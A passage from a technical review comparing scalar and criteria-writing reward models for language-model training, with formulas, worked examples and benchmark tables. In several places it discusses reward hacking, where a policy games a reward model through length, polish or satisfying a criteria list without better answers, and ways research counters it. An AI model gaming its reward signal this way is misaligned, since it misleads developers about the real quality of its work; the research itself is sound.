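Written criteria contributed to this success. In a separate test, the researchers started with a reward model that averaged 71.0% and added pairs that annotators had checked in three different ways. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had the written qualities and guideline for each pair, and by 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and other tools. The Skywork models show that a reward model can be accurate without writing anything when it judges, but they don't show that criteria are useless, since people and language models used them to produce the labels.

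Skywork also used its reward models to train a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks before reinforcement learning. Training with an older Skywork reward model of about the same size lowered the average to 31.6, while training with the new 8-billion-parameter one raised it to 40.9, just above the 40.2 of Meta's own chat version. The better labels therefore helped in training as well as on accuracy tests. The experiment included no generative reward model, so it doesn't show which design trains better policies.

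### What a single number leaves out

Reasoning is one weakness of Bradley-Terry models. On JudgeBench, the Llama-based Skywork model scored 75.5% on the reasoning pairs and 78.6% on the coding pairs. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, scored 89.8% and 100% at its highest effort setting. The Skywork model led on knowledge questions, by 76.6% to 67.5%, and was slightly ahead in maths. This is roughly what one would expect if a single pass recalls facts well but traces long chains of steps badly. Later judges have widened the lead on JudgeBench, but not on every benchmark. Kimi-K3 is more than 13 points ahead of the Skywork model on JudgeBench but about nine points behind it on pairs from RM-Bench, although the two teams used different set-ups.

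Critics also object that a bare score gives no reasons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) connects this to the missing zero point, because a developer who can't see why an answer scored 1.6, or what 1.6 means, can't choose a trustworthy cut-off for good answers. The paper's model still needs only a single pass, but it outputs a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The chance that one answer beats another is then the chance that its rating is higher. Some training pairs also carry the labels good, normal or bad, which tie parts of the scale to those levels of quality. These labels raised average accuracy on PPE and RMB by only 0.3 to 1.0 points, so they are mostly useful for making scores comparable across queries.

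Another remedy, from Zhang and colleagues, is to add a second output layer that scores qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity in the same pass. A reader can then see which quality lowered an answer's score, but not which sentence was responsible.

Zhang and colleagues mainly aimed to stop reward hacking, where a policy scores well without writing better answers, often by making them longer or more polished. They used prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data, and a larger reward model judged the results. A scalar model with a separate output for length improved best-of-N selection slightly, but reinforcement learning with it made the policy's answers worse. Another scalar model, trained with an additional text-generation loss, helped in reinforcement learning, but its best-of-N choices got worse as the number of candidates grew. The design with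 quality scores did better than both in both settings. However, no people judged the answers, and the policy was small, with 2 billion parameters.

Better labels also reduce the bias towards style. On RM-Bench's hard cases, where style favours the wrong answer, an earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model chose correctly 42.1% of the time, while the new Llama version does so 86.5% of the time. The new Qwen version scores 70.1% on these cases, against 91.9% when style favours the right answer, so better labels don't remove the bias in every base model.

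Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, criticise the loss itself. It handles a pair with a slight difference in quality exactly like a pair with a huge one, and this makes it sensitive to wrong labels. They worked on role-playing chatbots, where even experts find it hard to say which reply suits a character better. Their solution subtracts a margin $M$ from the gap:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-}) - M\right)$$

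The margin comes from the probabilities the reward model assigns to the two replies as text. It is large when the preferred reply is much more likely than the rejected one, and negative when the rejected reply is more likely. For the pair with scores 2.0 and 0.5, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.47, so training continues to widen the gap between the scores. A negative margin reduces the influence of a label that looks doubtful, but risks doing the same to labels that are correct but surprising. Fang and colleagues report 13% better preference rankings than with the plain loss.

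Disagreement between people is a harder problem, because scores can only put answers in a single order. Suppose 60% of users prefer short replies and 40% prefer long ones. The gap between the two scores settles at log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which accurately reflects the split. But best-of-N selection always picks the short reply, so the 40% never get the long replies they prefer. No set of scores can fit a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

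Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one reward model may not capture conflicting preferences. They partly avoided the issue when cleaning their data by prioritizing objective and uncontroversial pairs, dropping pairs that annotators couldn't decide, and telling annotators to follow the written guideline instead of their own taste. In early trials, they noticed that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn accidental features such as text format. A generative reward model that gives everyone one verdict has the same difficulty, unless its criteria change with the user.

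Unlike DeepSeek-GRM, a scalar model gains nothing from judging the same answer again, but its users can use the extra compute to generate more candidate answers. In the Skywork tests, best-of-N results kept improving as N grew, with one exception across all models and tasks. More candidates make the final answer better, but they can't correct a pair that the reward model has misjudged.

### Designs between the two

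Several teams have tried to combine written reasoning with the Bradley-Terry loss. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes CLoud, a model that keeps both the layer that predicts words and the layer that outputs a score. CLoud reads one answer, writes a critique without a separate list of criteria, and then computes a score from the query, the answer and the critique.

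Training has three steps. The model first learns to imitate critiques by Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger language model. It then writes its own critiques of all the training answers to replace Llama's. Finally, it trains on the Bradley-Terry loss and the critique-writing loss together, so that it keeps its ability to write critiques while learning to score. The second step matters because the trained model scores answers using only its own critiques. Without this replacement, the win rate from picking the best of 16 answers on the chat benchmark ArenaHard fell by 3.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points for the 70-billion-parameter one.

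CLoud scored higher on RewardBench than plain Bradley-Terry models built on the same base, by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 at 70 billion. Its gains in best-of-16 selection were smaller, at 1.84 and 0.89 points. Both kinds of model were trained on preference labels from the 405-billion-parameter model, but only CLoud also learned from that model's critiques. Part of its advantage may therefore come from the extra teaching rather than from writing a critique before scoring. Averaging the scores from several critiques added at most 0.7 points, on reasoning tasks.

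A workshop version, *Critique-Out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, 2024), suggests that critiques can represent diverse preferences more faithfully than a score that averages over people. A critique can mention that some readers would want more detail, but CLoud still turns it into one number. Higher accuracy on RewardBench is no evidence that this number reflects minority preferences any better.

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the word-predicting layer but writes no reasons. It shows a language model the query and both answers and trains it to predict one token, A or B. Before this training, the model learns to generate pairs of answers to queries, which requires no preference labels. To score a single answer, GRAM compares it with a reference answer in both orders and averages the two probabilities.

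The training uses label smoothing, which means that the target for the correct token is slightly below 100%. With a smoothing factor $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the model aims for 90% on the right letter and 10% on the wrong one. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the network's raw outputs for the right and the wrong letter. The probability of the right letter is then $\sigma(\Delta)$, and the loss is

$$-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta) + \epsilon\Delta$$

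because $\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ equals $\log\sigma(\Delta) - \Delta$. The first term on the right is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second is a penalty on large gaps, so the loss is lowest at a gap of log 9, or about 2.2, and confidence stops growing there. The match is in the form of the loss only. GRAM's outputs depend on both answers at once, so they don't have to add up to one consistent ranking of three or more answers.

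When Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative model on the same preference data, the scalar model did better on new examples from that dataset but worse on RewardBench. They think the ranking loss makes it easy for a strong network to overfit. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base, their full method, GRAM, beat the scalar model by 11.0 points on RewardBench and a plain generative model by 5.1. Since neither generative model wrote critiques, some of the benefit that people credit to written critiques may come from keeping the word-predicting layer.

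Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, go furthest in joining the two designs. Their model writes an assessment of one answer, and then a fixed question follows, such as whether the response is good. The probability of the word "Yes" serves as the answer's strength. Different assessments lead to different probabilities, so the strength $p(y)$ is the average over all the assessments that the model might write:

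$$P(y^{+} \succ y^{-}) = \frac{p(y^{+})}{p(y^{+}) + p(y^{-})}$$

This is the 1952 Bradley-Terry formula with $\log p(y)$ as the score, and the gradient has the same structure. If the preferred answer has a strength of 0.6 and the other has 0.3, the model assigns the preferred answer a probability of two thirds, so the gradient for this pair has a weight of one third.

To estimate the averages, the team samples four assessments per answer. Suppose the preferred answer's assessments lead to "Yes" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Each assessment's reward is its share of the total, here 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.13, and GRPO reinforces the two that are above average. For the rejected answer, GRPO instead reinforces assessments with below-average probabilities of "Yes". Outcome-only reinforcement learning, by contrast, puts no extra weight on pairs the model badly misjudges.

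The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, with training and test pairs for each of three tasks. The team counted any accuracy under 50% as 50%.

| Training method | Helpful and harmless | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no written reasoning | 67.4 | 63.4 | 80.4 |
| GRAM | 67.1 | 50.0 | 71.9 |
| Outcome-only reinforcement learning, pairwise | 65.3 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| Outcome-only reinforcement learning, pointwise | 58.7 | 50.0 | 58.4 |
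| Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization | 72.2 | 65.2 | 84.2 |

The plain scalar model beats every generative method except the one that also uses the Bradley-Terry loss. GRAM's weak result is consistent with the finding by Wang and colleagues that scalar models do better on data similar to their training data. An experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model suggests that the weighting matters most, since removing it cut maths accuracy from 81.6% to 62.1%. Giving a Bradley-Terry model ready-made assessments to read changed its accuracy by at most one point on any task, so the benefit came from training the model to write useful assessments.

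The very low scores for outcome-only training call for some caution because Feng and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, and small models that haven't practised the required output format often fail to produce a readable verdict. To check this, they tested the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, which had gone through both stages, and it reached just 55.0% on the maths pairs. That is hard to reconcile with its much higher scores on RewardBench. A prompt unlike its training prompt may have lowered its score.

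## The case for writing criteria first: how generative reward models do it

A proof should be valid, medical advice should be accurate, and a note to a neighbour may only need to be short and friendly. A Bradley-Terry reward model judges all three with one network, and nobody can see which standard it applied to each. Advocates of criteria-writing reward models want the model to write down what a particular query calls for before it judges the answers.

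Early language-model judges used a fixed list of criteria for each type of task, while newer systems increasingly generate criteria for each query, according to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*. People have also written lists to guide training, as in Constitutional AI, where a language model critiques answers against principles that its developers wrote in advance. Liu and colleagues, who developed DeepSeek-GRM, object that such lists are inflexible, cover too little and may be biased.

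Developers can also read criteria written in plain text and notice that the word limit is missing. They can have the model write several sets for the same query and combine the verdicts, train it to write better criteria, or pass its criteria to another judge. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the criteria that DeepSeek-GRM had written for the test queries, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.1% on RewardBench's hard chat section and from 56.0% to 58.3% on PPE pairs that test instruction following. GPT-4o's own criteria slightly lowered both scores, so the quality of the criteria matters. However, DeepSeek-GRM had seen the answers when it wrote its criteria, so they may have hinted at the answer it preferred.

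### DeepSeek-GRM: criteria, critique and scores in one text

DeepSeek-GRM reads the query, the answers and four general criteria. It then writes its own weighted criteria, a critique and a score for each answer, all in one continuous text. The scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10. In the prompt's scale, a 10 means the answer meets the criteria perfectly, a 6 means it meets only some parts of them, and a 1 means it doesn't meet them at all.

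In symbols, the model draws $m$ criteria $p_j$ from the query $x$ and the $n$ answers $y_i$, and then draws the critique $C$ from all of these:

$$\{p_j\}_{j=1}^{m} \sim p_\theta\left(x, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{n}\right), \qquad C \sim r_\theta\left(x, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{n}, \{p_j\}_{j=1}^{m}\right)$$

The subscript $\theta$ appears in both expressions because the same network writes the criteria and the scored critique. It generates each word based on the words before it, so the criteria can influence the critique and the scores, but no code applies the weights to calculate the overall score. In one published evaluation of two programs, DeepSeek-GRM assigned weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent to its specific criteria. It then rated one program on the four general criteria rather than the specific ones, giving it 8, 6, 8 and 8. Its overall score was 7, although the average of those ratings was 7.5.

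DeepSeek-GRM can score different numbers of answers at once. On the RMB sets with several answers per query, it picked the most helpful answer 62.3% of the time when it scored them all together and 62.1% when it compared the best answer with each of the others in turn. On harmlessness, the figures were 57.0% and 57.5%. A developer can therefore score a whole group of answers together with little or no loss of accuracy.

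Liu and colleagues call their training method Self-Principled Critique Tuning. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, the model goes through outcome-only reinforcement learning with GRPO. If the label marks answer $j$ as the best and $S_i$ is the score that the model wrote for answer $i$, the reward for the whole evaluation is

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_j > S_i \text{ for every other answer } i \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

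Some training examples contain only one answer to a question with a known solution. For these, the model receives the +1 only if it writes 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose the label favours B, and the model writes four evaluations that score A and B at 6–8, 4–9, 7–8 and 7–7. The first three get a reward of +1. The tie gets −1, because B has to score strictly higher. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so GRPO makes the three successful evaluations more likely, with a weight of 0.58 each, and the tied one less likely, with a weight of 1.73. The same weight applies to every word of an evaluation, including its criteria. Good criteria therefore become less likely when a careless critique follows them, and poor criteria become more likely when the verdict is right by luck. Over many examples these errors should partly cancel out, and criteria that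 regularly lead to right verdicts should become more likely.

The reward does not depend on the size of the gap between the two scores. Scoring the better response 8 and the other 7 earns the same reward as scoring them 9 and 4, so the model is not directly trained on how far apart the scores should be. If all four evaluations of a pair earn the same reward, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from that pair under GRPO. Liu and colleagues therefore removed examples that a smaller model had judged correctly in all three attempts.

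Reinforcement learning also changed the length of the model's evaluations. They grew most on the reasoning section of RewardBench, barely changed on ordinary chat, and became slightly shorter on safety.

### Voting over several sets of criteria

To use more compute on a judgement, DeepSeek-GRM repeats the whole process with the answers in a random order each time. Every sample has its own criteria, critique and scores, and the final score of an answer is the sum over the $k$ samples:

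$$S_i^{*} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

Here is an example with three samples:

| Sample | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 18 |

A wins, although the second sample scored B higher. Ties also become rarer, because one sample has only ten possible scores, while the sum of three has 28, from 3 to 30.

Summing scores can choose a different winner than a majority vote. If three samples scored A and B 7–6, 7–6 and 4–9, a majority vote would choose A by two to one, while the totals would favour B by 21 to 18. One sample with a large gap can outweigh two with small gaps, which helps if the model's large gaps are more reliable than its small ones. The +1/−1 reward doesn't train the model to make them so, so their reliability depends on what the model learned elsewhere.

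Three samples are also very few. If a fourth sample scored the answers in the table 5–8, B would lead by 26 to 25.

Each set of criteria reflects one perspective on the query, so resampling the criteria, and not just the scores, should better represent the range of reasonable standards. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats a set of criteria as one draw from a distribution of possible sets, and describes reward hacking as overfitting to a single brittle draw. A policy that learns to satisfy one list exactly may do badly on another equally sensible list. But voting can't correct an error that most samples share, such as overlooking the same bug in most of 32 samples.

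Some samples are bad, so Liu and colleagues trained a second network, the meta reward model, to filter them. It takes the query, the answers and a complete evaluation as input, and outputs a single score for how likely the verdict is to be right. The team trained it on evaluations whose verdicts they had already checked against preference labels. By default, only the top-scoring half of the samples counts towards the total.

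The earlier programming query, where three runs gave totals of 20 and 27, shows how the filter works. The meta reward model gave the uninformative 8–8 evaluation a score of −15.8 and the other two 1.3 and 1.7. Because of the training loss, these scores can be read as log-odds, corresponding to probabilities of practically zero, 79% and 84%. Without the tied evaluation, the correct program wins by 19 to 12.

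The table shows how voting and filtering affect accuracy. The first row is a single greedy judgement, made without random sampling. The last row is the Bradley-Terry model that the same team trained from the same base model with compatible data.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, one greedy judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
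| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes with filtering | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| Bradley-Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |

Filtering improves accuracy more than voting does. With eight filtered samples, DeepSeek-GRM averages 72.0, a point more than with 32 unfiltered ones. The filter is a scalar reward model, so the most accurate version of DeepSeek-GRM uses a scalar score to choose which written reasons to count. Even this version scores below the Bradley-Terry model on both halves of PPE, and it leads on average only because of its results on RewardBench and RMB.

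On PPE Correctness, filtering helped mainly with instruction following, where accuracy rose from 61.0% to 70.4%. It rose only from 69.4% to 70.0% on maths and from 49.9% to 50.8% on code, which is no better than guessing. A criterion such as "the code must be correct" is sound, but it doesn't help a judge that can't identify correct code. Liu and colleagues found the same problem when they read ten wrong judgements from each test. The criteria were mostly right, but the judge misapplied them, especially in tasks that involved counting, pattern matching or expert knowledge. Badly chosen weights also caused some errors. When the team supplied the known solution to each question, accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 59.8% to 91.6%.

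### RM-R1: solve the problem before judging it

A reward model rarely has a known solution, but it can try to produce one. This is the idea behind the chain of rubrics in RM-R1, the pairwise reward model by Chen and colleagues. The prompt takes the model through these steps:

1. Decide whether the query is a chat task or a reasoning task. Reasoning covers maths, code and questions that need expert knowledge or several steps of deduction. Chat covers the rest, including safety questions.
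2. For a chat task, write criteria for the query, give each a weight, and justify the choice. For a reasoning task, solve the problem and write down the solution.
3. Compare the two answers against the criteria or the solution, quoting or summarising the passages that matter.
4. Name the better answer, A or B.

Like DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 receives the answers from the start, and its verdict gets a reward of +1 or −1 in reinforcement learning. Before that stage, RM-R1 is trained to imitate evaluations by stronger models.

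On reasoning tasks, correctness is the only criterion that matters much, and the model judges answers against its own solution instead of a list of criteria. On RM-Bench, the strongest 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 judged 91.8% of maths comparisons and 74.1% of code comparisons correctly, compared with 73% and 63% for the best earlier models tested. The chain of rubrics explains only part of this improvement, because this version started from a model that had already learned step-by-step reasoning from 800,000 examples. But if the model's own solution is wrong, it will tend to mark down a correct answer and may favour one that contains the same mistake.

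Chen and colleagues illustrate the chat branch with a user who asked for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A is a bare list of eleven symptoms. Answer B introduces the disease, explains seven symptoms, and advises the user to see a healthcare provider. RM-R1 wrote four criteria and weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. Its stated reason for the accuracy weight was that correct information is crucial in medical matters. It then judged that some items in A's list, such as painful red or yellow skin lesions and vision loss, aren't typical of the disease, and chose B.

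To see how much depends on the weights, one can use the formula from the survey of rubric-guided reinforcement learning, which multiplies the score $s$ for each criterion $c_k$ by its weight $w_k$ and adds up the results:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Suppose response A deserves 5 for accuracy, 9 for comprehensiveness, 8 for clarity and 6 for helpfulness, and response B deserves 9, 7, 6 and 8, in the same order. With RM-R1's weights, B's weighted sum would be 7.7 and A's 6.9, although RM-R1 doesn't calculate these sums. If 30 percentage points moved from accuracy to clarity, A would win by 7.8 to 6.8.

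A version of the model that had skipped the imitation stage made roughly this second choice. It chose A, praising its list as relevant, comprehensive and well organised. Chen and colleagues conclude that the imitation stage teaches RM-R1 to write criteria that fit the question, though one hand-picked case is weak evidence. RM-R1's critique is also open to question, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and doctors count vision problems among its complications. Accuracy was an appropriate criterion, but applying it required medical knowledge that the model may have lacked.

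### Separate models for writing and judging

DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 write new criteria for every judgement. Liu and colleagues suggest in the DeepSeek-GRM paper that a model could write the criteria ahead of time and store them, which would make training with such reward models more efficient. Several later systems use one model to write the criteria and another to judge by them. Good examples for training the criteria-writing model are hard to find, since preference data contain only answers and labels.

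Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, derive the criteria from the labels. They show a language model a query with a preferred and a rejected answer, and ask it to list the query's explicit demands, such as a length limit, as hard rules. The model must then note every concrete reason why the preferred answer is better and turn each reason into a general principle that could apply to any answer. For example, "The preferred answer correctly says that Zeus is a myth" would have to become something like "the response is factually accurate". The prompt rules out criteria that still mention names, events or facts from the answers.

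A language model then judges the same two answers by these criteria, and the team keeps the criteria only if the verdict matches the label. If a query has more than two ranked answers, the model judges every pair, and the criteria must pass a threshold of one half correct. For example, four answers make six pairs. If the model judges four pairs correctly, the criteria pass, and those four pairs go into the training data.

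This filter removes criteria that lead the judge to the wrong answer, but it lets many useless ones through. If the judge would choose the right answer 75% of the time without any criteria, irrelevant criteria that don't affect its choice will also pass 75% of the time. A match with the label shows only that the criteria are compatible with the preference, not that they explain it.

The team fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B on the results, one to write the criteria and one to judge. The first model learns to write criteria from the query alone, although the model that originally drafted the criteria had also seen the answers. The judge starts with the most important rule that can be checked objectively, such as a word limit, and then goes through the other criteria.

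In one test case, the user asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. The writer lists eight criteria, including the paragraph limit as a hard rule and original expressions as a principle. The judge rejects the answer that runs over the limit. Two other generative reward models, which don't write a separate list of criteria, prefer that answer because it is more detailed or more vivid. One of them incorrectly writes that both answers keep to the limit.

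Some of the labels used for learning to write these criteria came from existing reward models rather than people. For the science and medical questions in OpenRubrics, Liu and colleagues used several reward models, including the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2, to rank the answers. Written criteria had helped to train that scalar model.

In OpenRubrics, the writer and the judge learn separately, and neither gets feedback on how well they work together. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, add this feedback. Their system, Rubric-ARM, starts with supervised fine-tuning on data of the same kind and then alternates between two phases of GRPO:

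- In the first phase, the writer stays fixed. It writes one set of criteria per query, which the system stores and reuses. The judge earns a reward for matching the preference label and another for addressing every criterion in the required format.
- In the second phase, the judge stays fixed. The writer produces criteria, the judge applies them once, and the writer earns 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

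The writer learns which criteria help this particular judge. If both were trained at once, the writer might receive a low reward for good criteria because the judge had just changed, and the judge would have to follow criteria that changed from one step to the next.

Xu and colleagues also explain why the judge should go first. Let $p(c)$ be the chance that the judge reaches the right verdict with criteria $c$, and let $u(c)$ be the change to the writer's weights that makes $c$ more likely. The variance of the writer's learning signal $\hat{g}$ is then

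$$\text{Var}(\hat{g}) = \mathbb{E}\left[p(c)\left(1 - p(c)\right)\lVert u(c) \rVert^2\right] + \text{Var}_c\left(p(c)\,u(c)\right)$$

The first term arises because the same criteria sometimes lead to a right verdict and sometimes to a wrong one. It is largest when $p(c)$ is one half, which means the judge is guessing. The second term comes from differences between sets of criteria. A judge that trains on stored criteria faces only the first kind of noise, so it can improve steadily and then give the writer a clearer signal. The formal proof also assumes that the writer's gradients aren't too small compared with the judge's.

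In the experiment, reversing the order lowered average accuracy over ten tests from 74.8% to 72.4%. Most of this drop comes from one test, the small instruction-following domain of RewardBench 2, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. The average gap on the other nine tests is only 0.8 points, so the effect of order may in general be smaller than 2.4 points.

The table compares the two systems with other judges on the same ten tests. Systems that use voting run the judge five times and take the majority decision.

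| Judge | Average accuracy | With five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, writing criteria and then judging | 58.9 | – |
| RM-R1, 7B, from a Qwen chat model | 61.7 | – |
| OpenRubrics, two 8B models | 70.1 | 73.0 |
| RM-R1, 32B, from a reasoning model | 74.0 | – |
| Rubric-ARM, two 8B models | 74.8 | 76.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, a general language model | 78.5 | – |

The comparison between OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM is the most informative, because both start from the same base model and similar data. It suggests that joint training adds nearly five points. The lead over RM-R1 is harder to interpret, because half of the ten tests check whether an answer obeys explicit instructions. That suits a system that lists hard rules first, and the training data for both rubric systems include pairs made for this skill. On the chat part of RM-Bench, the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 scores 74.2%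 and Rubric-ARM scores 69.2%.

*CDRRM* begins by criticizing OpenRubrics' data for containing redundant criteria. Most queries in it have at least seven, while people tend to base a preference on a few decisive points. When CDRRM's developers deleted one to three criteria at random from the training examples and retrained the reward model, accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points. They took this as proof of redundancy, although it would also happen if the criteria had little influence on the judge's decisions.

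In their method, a large language model first examines each answer separately on the dimensions relevant to the query, such as logic or safety. For every judgement, it has to quote the relevant part of the instruction and the passage in the answer that meets or breaks it. The model then compares the two sets of judgements and writes a short list of criteria that explains why one answer was preferred. As in OpenRubrics, the developers discard lists that don't lead a judge to the right label.

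*CDRRM* trained its criteria writer on only 3,000 such examples. With its criteria, an untrained Qwen3-8B judge averaged 85.8% on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, compared with 79.0% when the writer had learned from criteria produced in one step without the profiles. Training the writer on 1,000 examples gave an average of 85.6%, and training it on 12,000 gave 86.0%. The profiles therefore made more difference than the amount of data. *CDRRM* reports that its best version, with 14 billion parameters, beats all the scalar models in its comparison on average, but the comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, whose Llama version scores higher than CDRRM's 92.8% on RewardBench and 87.6% on RM-Bench.

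### Should the writer see the answers?

CDRRM's writer differs from those of OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM in another way. It reads the two answers before it writes the criteria. This choice divides the field:

| System | What the writer sees when it writes | How it learned to write criteria | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | Query and all answers | Fine-tuning, then reward for right verdicts | Score from 1 to 10 for each answer |
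| RM-R1 | Query and both answers | Imitating stronger models, then reward for right verdicts | A or B |
| CDRRM | Query and both answers | Examples drawn from labelled answers | A or B |
| OpenRubrics | Query only | Examples drawn from labelled answers | A or B |
| Rubric-ARM | Query only | Similar examples, then reward when the judge is right | A or B |

The argument for showing the answers to the model that writes the criteria is that nobody can foresee every way an answer might fail. In one example from *CDRRM*, a user requests an executive summary of a company's website. One answer is a complete paragraph, and the other is a long report with headings and bullet points that breaks off mid-sentence. CDRRM's criteria writer produced two criteria, that the summary must not stop mid-sentence and that it must not contain unrequested structural elements. Both describe faults of the second answer,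 and the judge chose the first. Without criteria, the same judge had praised the report as comprehensive and well structured. A writer that saw only the query would probably have produced criteria for accuracy, brevity and coverage of the main services, and the judge might then have chosen the report.

Criteria written from the query alone also tend to be vague. *RubricHub* (2026) calls this problem "rubric drift", in which the criteria become generic, invented or unrelated to what answers contain. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), criteria based only on a model's existing knowledge can be well formed but have little to do with the facts of the task. The paper instead uses a research agent to construct the criteria.

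However, a writer that has seen the answers can choose one first and then write criteria to justify it. If it favours the longer of the two notes to the drumming neighbour, it can add a criterion that the note should show appreciation for the neighbour's playing. This sounds reasonable, but only the long note meets it, so the verdict is settled before the judge begins. Under outcome-only training, the writer still earns the full reward whenever its initial choice was right. A reader can then see from the criteria which answer the writer preferred, but learns little about why.

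Rubric-ARM's writer can't do this, since it isn't given the answers. It can still learn general preferences from the labels. If annotators usually preferred shorter answers, the writer would get more reward for including brevity in every rubric, even for queries where detail is useful.

Another reason to write criteria without seeing the answers is to keep judgments comparable. Criteria based on the differences between answers A and B may omit a fault that both share, such as exceeding the word limit. This does no harm when choosing between the two, but it makes the verdict a poor guide to whether either is good enough. Comparisons with a third answer, C, would introduce new criteria, so A could beat B by one standard, B could beat C by another, and C could beat A by a third. *CriticGen* (2026) goes furthest in tailoring criteria to the answers, with a separate set of criteria and a separate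 description of the score levels for each answer. This is useful for telling a writer what to fix, but risky for ranking two answers, because a 4 for one and a 3 for the other refer to different scales.

In reinforcement learning, whether the criteria writer sees the answers also affects how many lists it has to write. If a policy generates eight answers to a query, a writer that sees only the query produces one list, which can be used for all eight and for later answers to the same query. CDRRM would have to write a new list for each pair. DeepSeek-GRM writes one list for all eight answers, but a new one for every new group.

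Newer systems try to get the benefits of both. *MatrixReward* (2026) shows the writer four ranked answers but asks for criteria to judge future ones. The writer may use the differences between the answers to find relevant qualities, but it must treat the ranking only as guidance, tie each criterion to the query, and not mention the answers it saw. The prompt in *Rubricon* (2026) can include an expert's answer, with a warning that other good answers should still pass. RubricHub also gives the writer a reference answer, and it combines criteria from several models because each model overlooks different things.

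In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the writer doesn't see the answers but is told to consider likely failures as well as the demands of the query. The judge may then use only the listed criteria. This stops it from deciding on length or style, but it also means that a fault missing from the list, such as a text that breaks off, doesn't count against a response. Fu and colleagues' prompts show the trade-off in hiding the answers. The writer is told to produce criteria that apply to any response when it sees no sample answer, and criteria that help tell good responses from bad when it sees one.

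*GenRubric* (2026) trains a model to write criteria from the query alone, without preference labels. It compares several sets of criteria for a query by the answers they lead to, and favours a set if its answers also do well under the other sets. This avoids the annotators' biases, but if sets share a mistake, their answers will do well under each other's criteria.

The published scores don't show which choice is better. On RM-Bench, *CDRRM* reports 86.1% for its own criteria with an untrained judge and 62.2% for OpenRubrics' model, both using Qwen3-8B. But CDRRM also learned from a different teacher model and from detailed profiles of the answers, so seeing the answers can explain only part of the gap. Accuracy on pairs also favours a model that sees the answers before writing criteria, because it rewards criteria that separate those two answers.

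*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) tests generated criteria in a way that is closer to how a policy would use them. It revises an answer to meet more of the generated criteria, then checks whether the answer also scores higher on an expert's list. Most criteria writers were somewhat useful on answers by GPT-5.6-Terra, a recent language model. But meeting all the generated criteria often failed to raise the expert score, and a policy trained on criteria that fail in this way would learn to satisfy the list without writing better answers.

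## What supervised fine-tuning contributes to stable training

OpenRubrics and CDRRM train their criteria writers with supervised fine-tuning alone. DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and Rubric-ARM use it to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and *UniCreative* calls it a crucial stabiliser. Researchers use the word "stable" for three different things, however:

- In a stable training run, the reward doesn't collapse.
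- With a stable format, the model reliably writes its criteria, critique and verdict in a layout that a program can read.
- Stable verdicts stay the same when the model judges a pair again or when the answers swap places.

A model can have one kind of stability without the others. A judge that always writes "A is better" follows the format perfectly and gives the same verdict on every sample, but swapping the two answers changes which one it picks.

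Chen and colleagues tracked the reward during RM-R1's training, and Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, did the same for a reward model that writes criteria for judging images. Chen and colleagues also tried adding a separate reward for correct format, while Liu and colleagues explain how they preserved DeepSeek-GRM's format without one. Their experiments also compare single verdicts with votes, which gives indirect evidence about how stable the verdicts are. Most other results on fine-tuning concern accuracy, which can rise while any of the three gets worse.

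### From preference pairs to training text

Preference pairs contain no evaluation for a model to imitate. Developers deal with this in three ways:

- With label-only data, the model reads the query and both answers and learns to write one token, A or B. It gets no practice in writing criteria or critiques.
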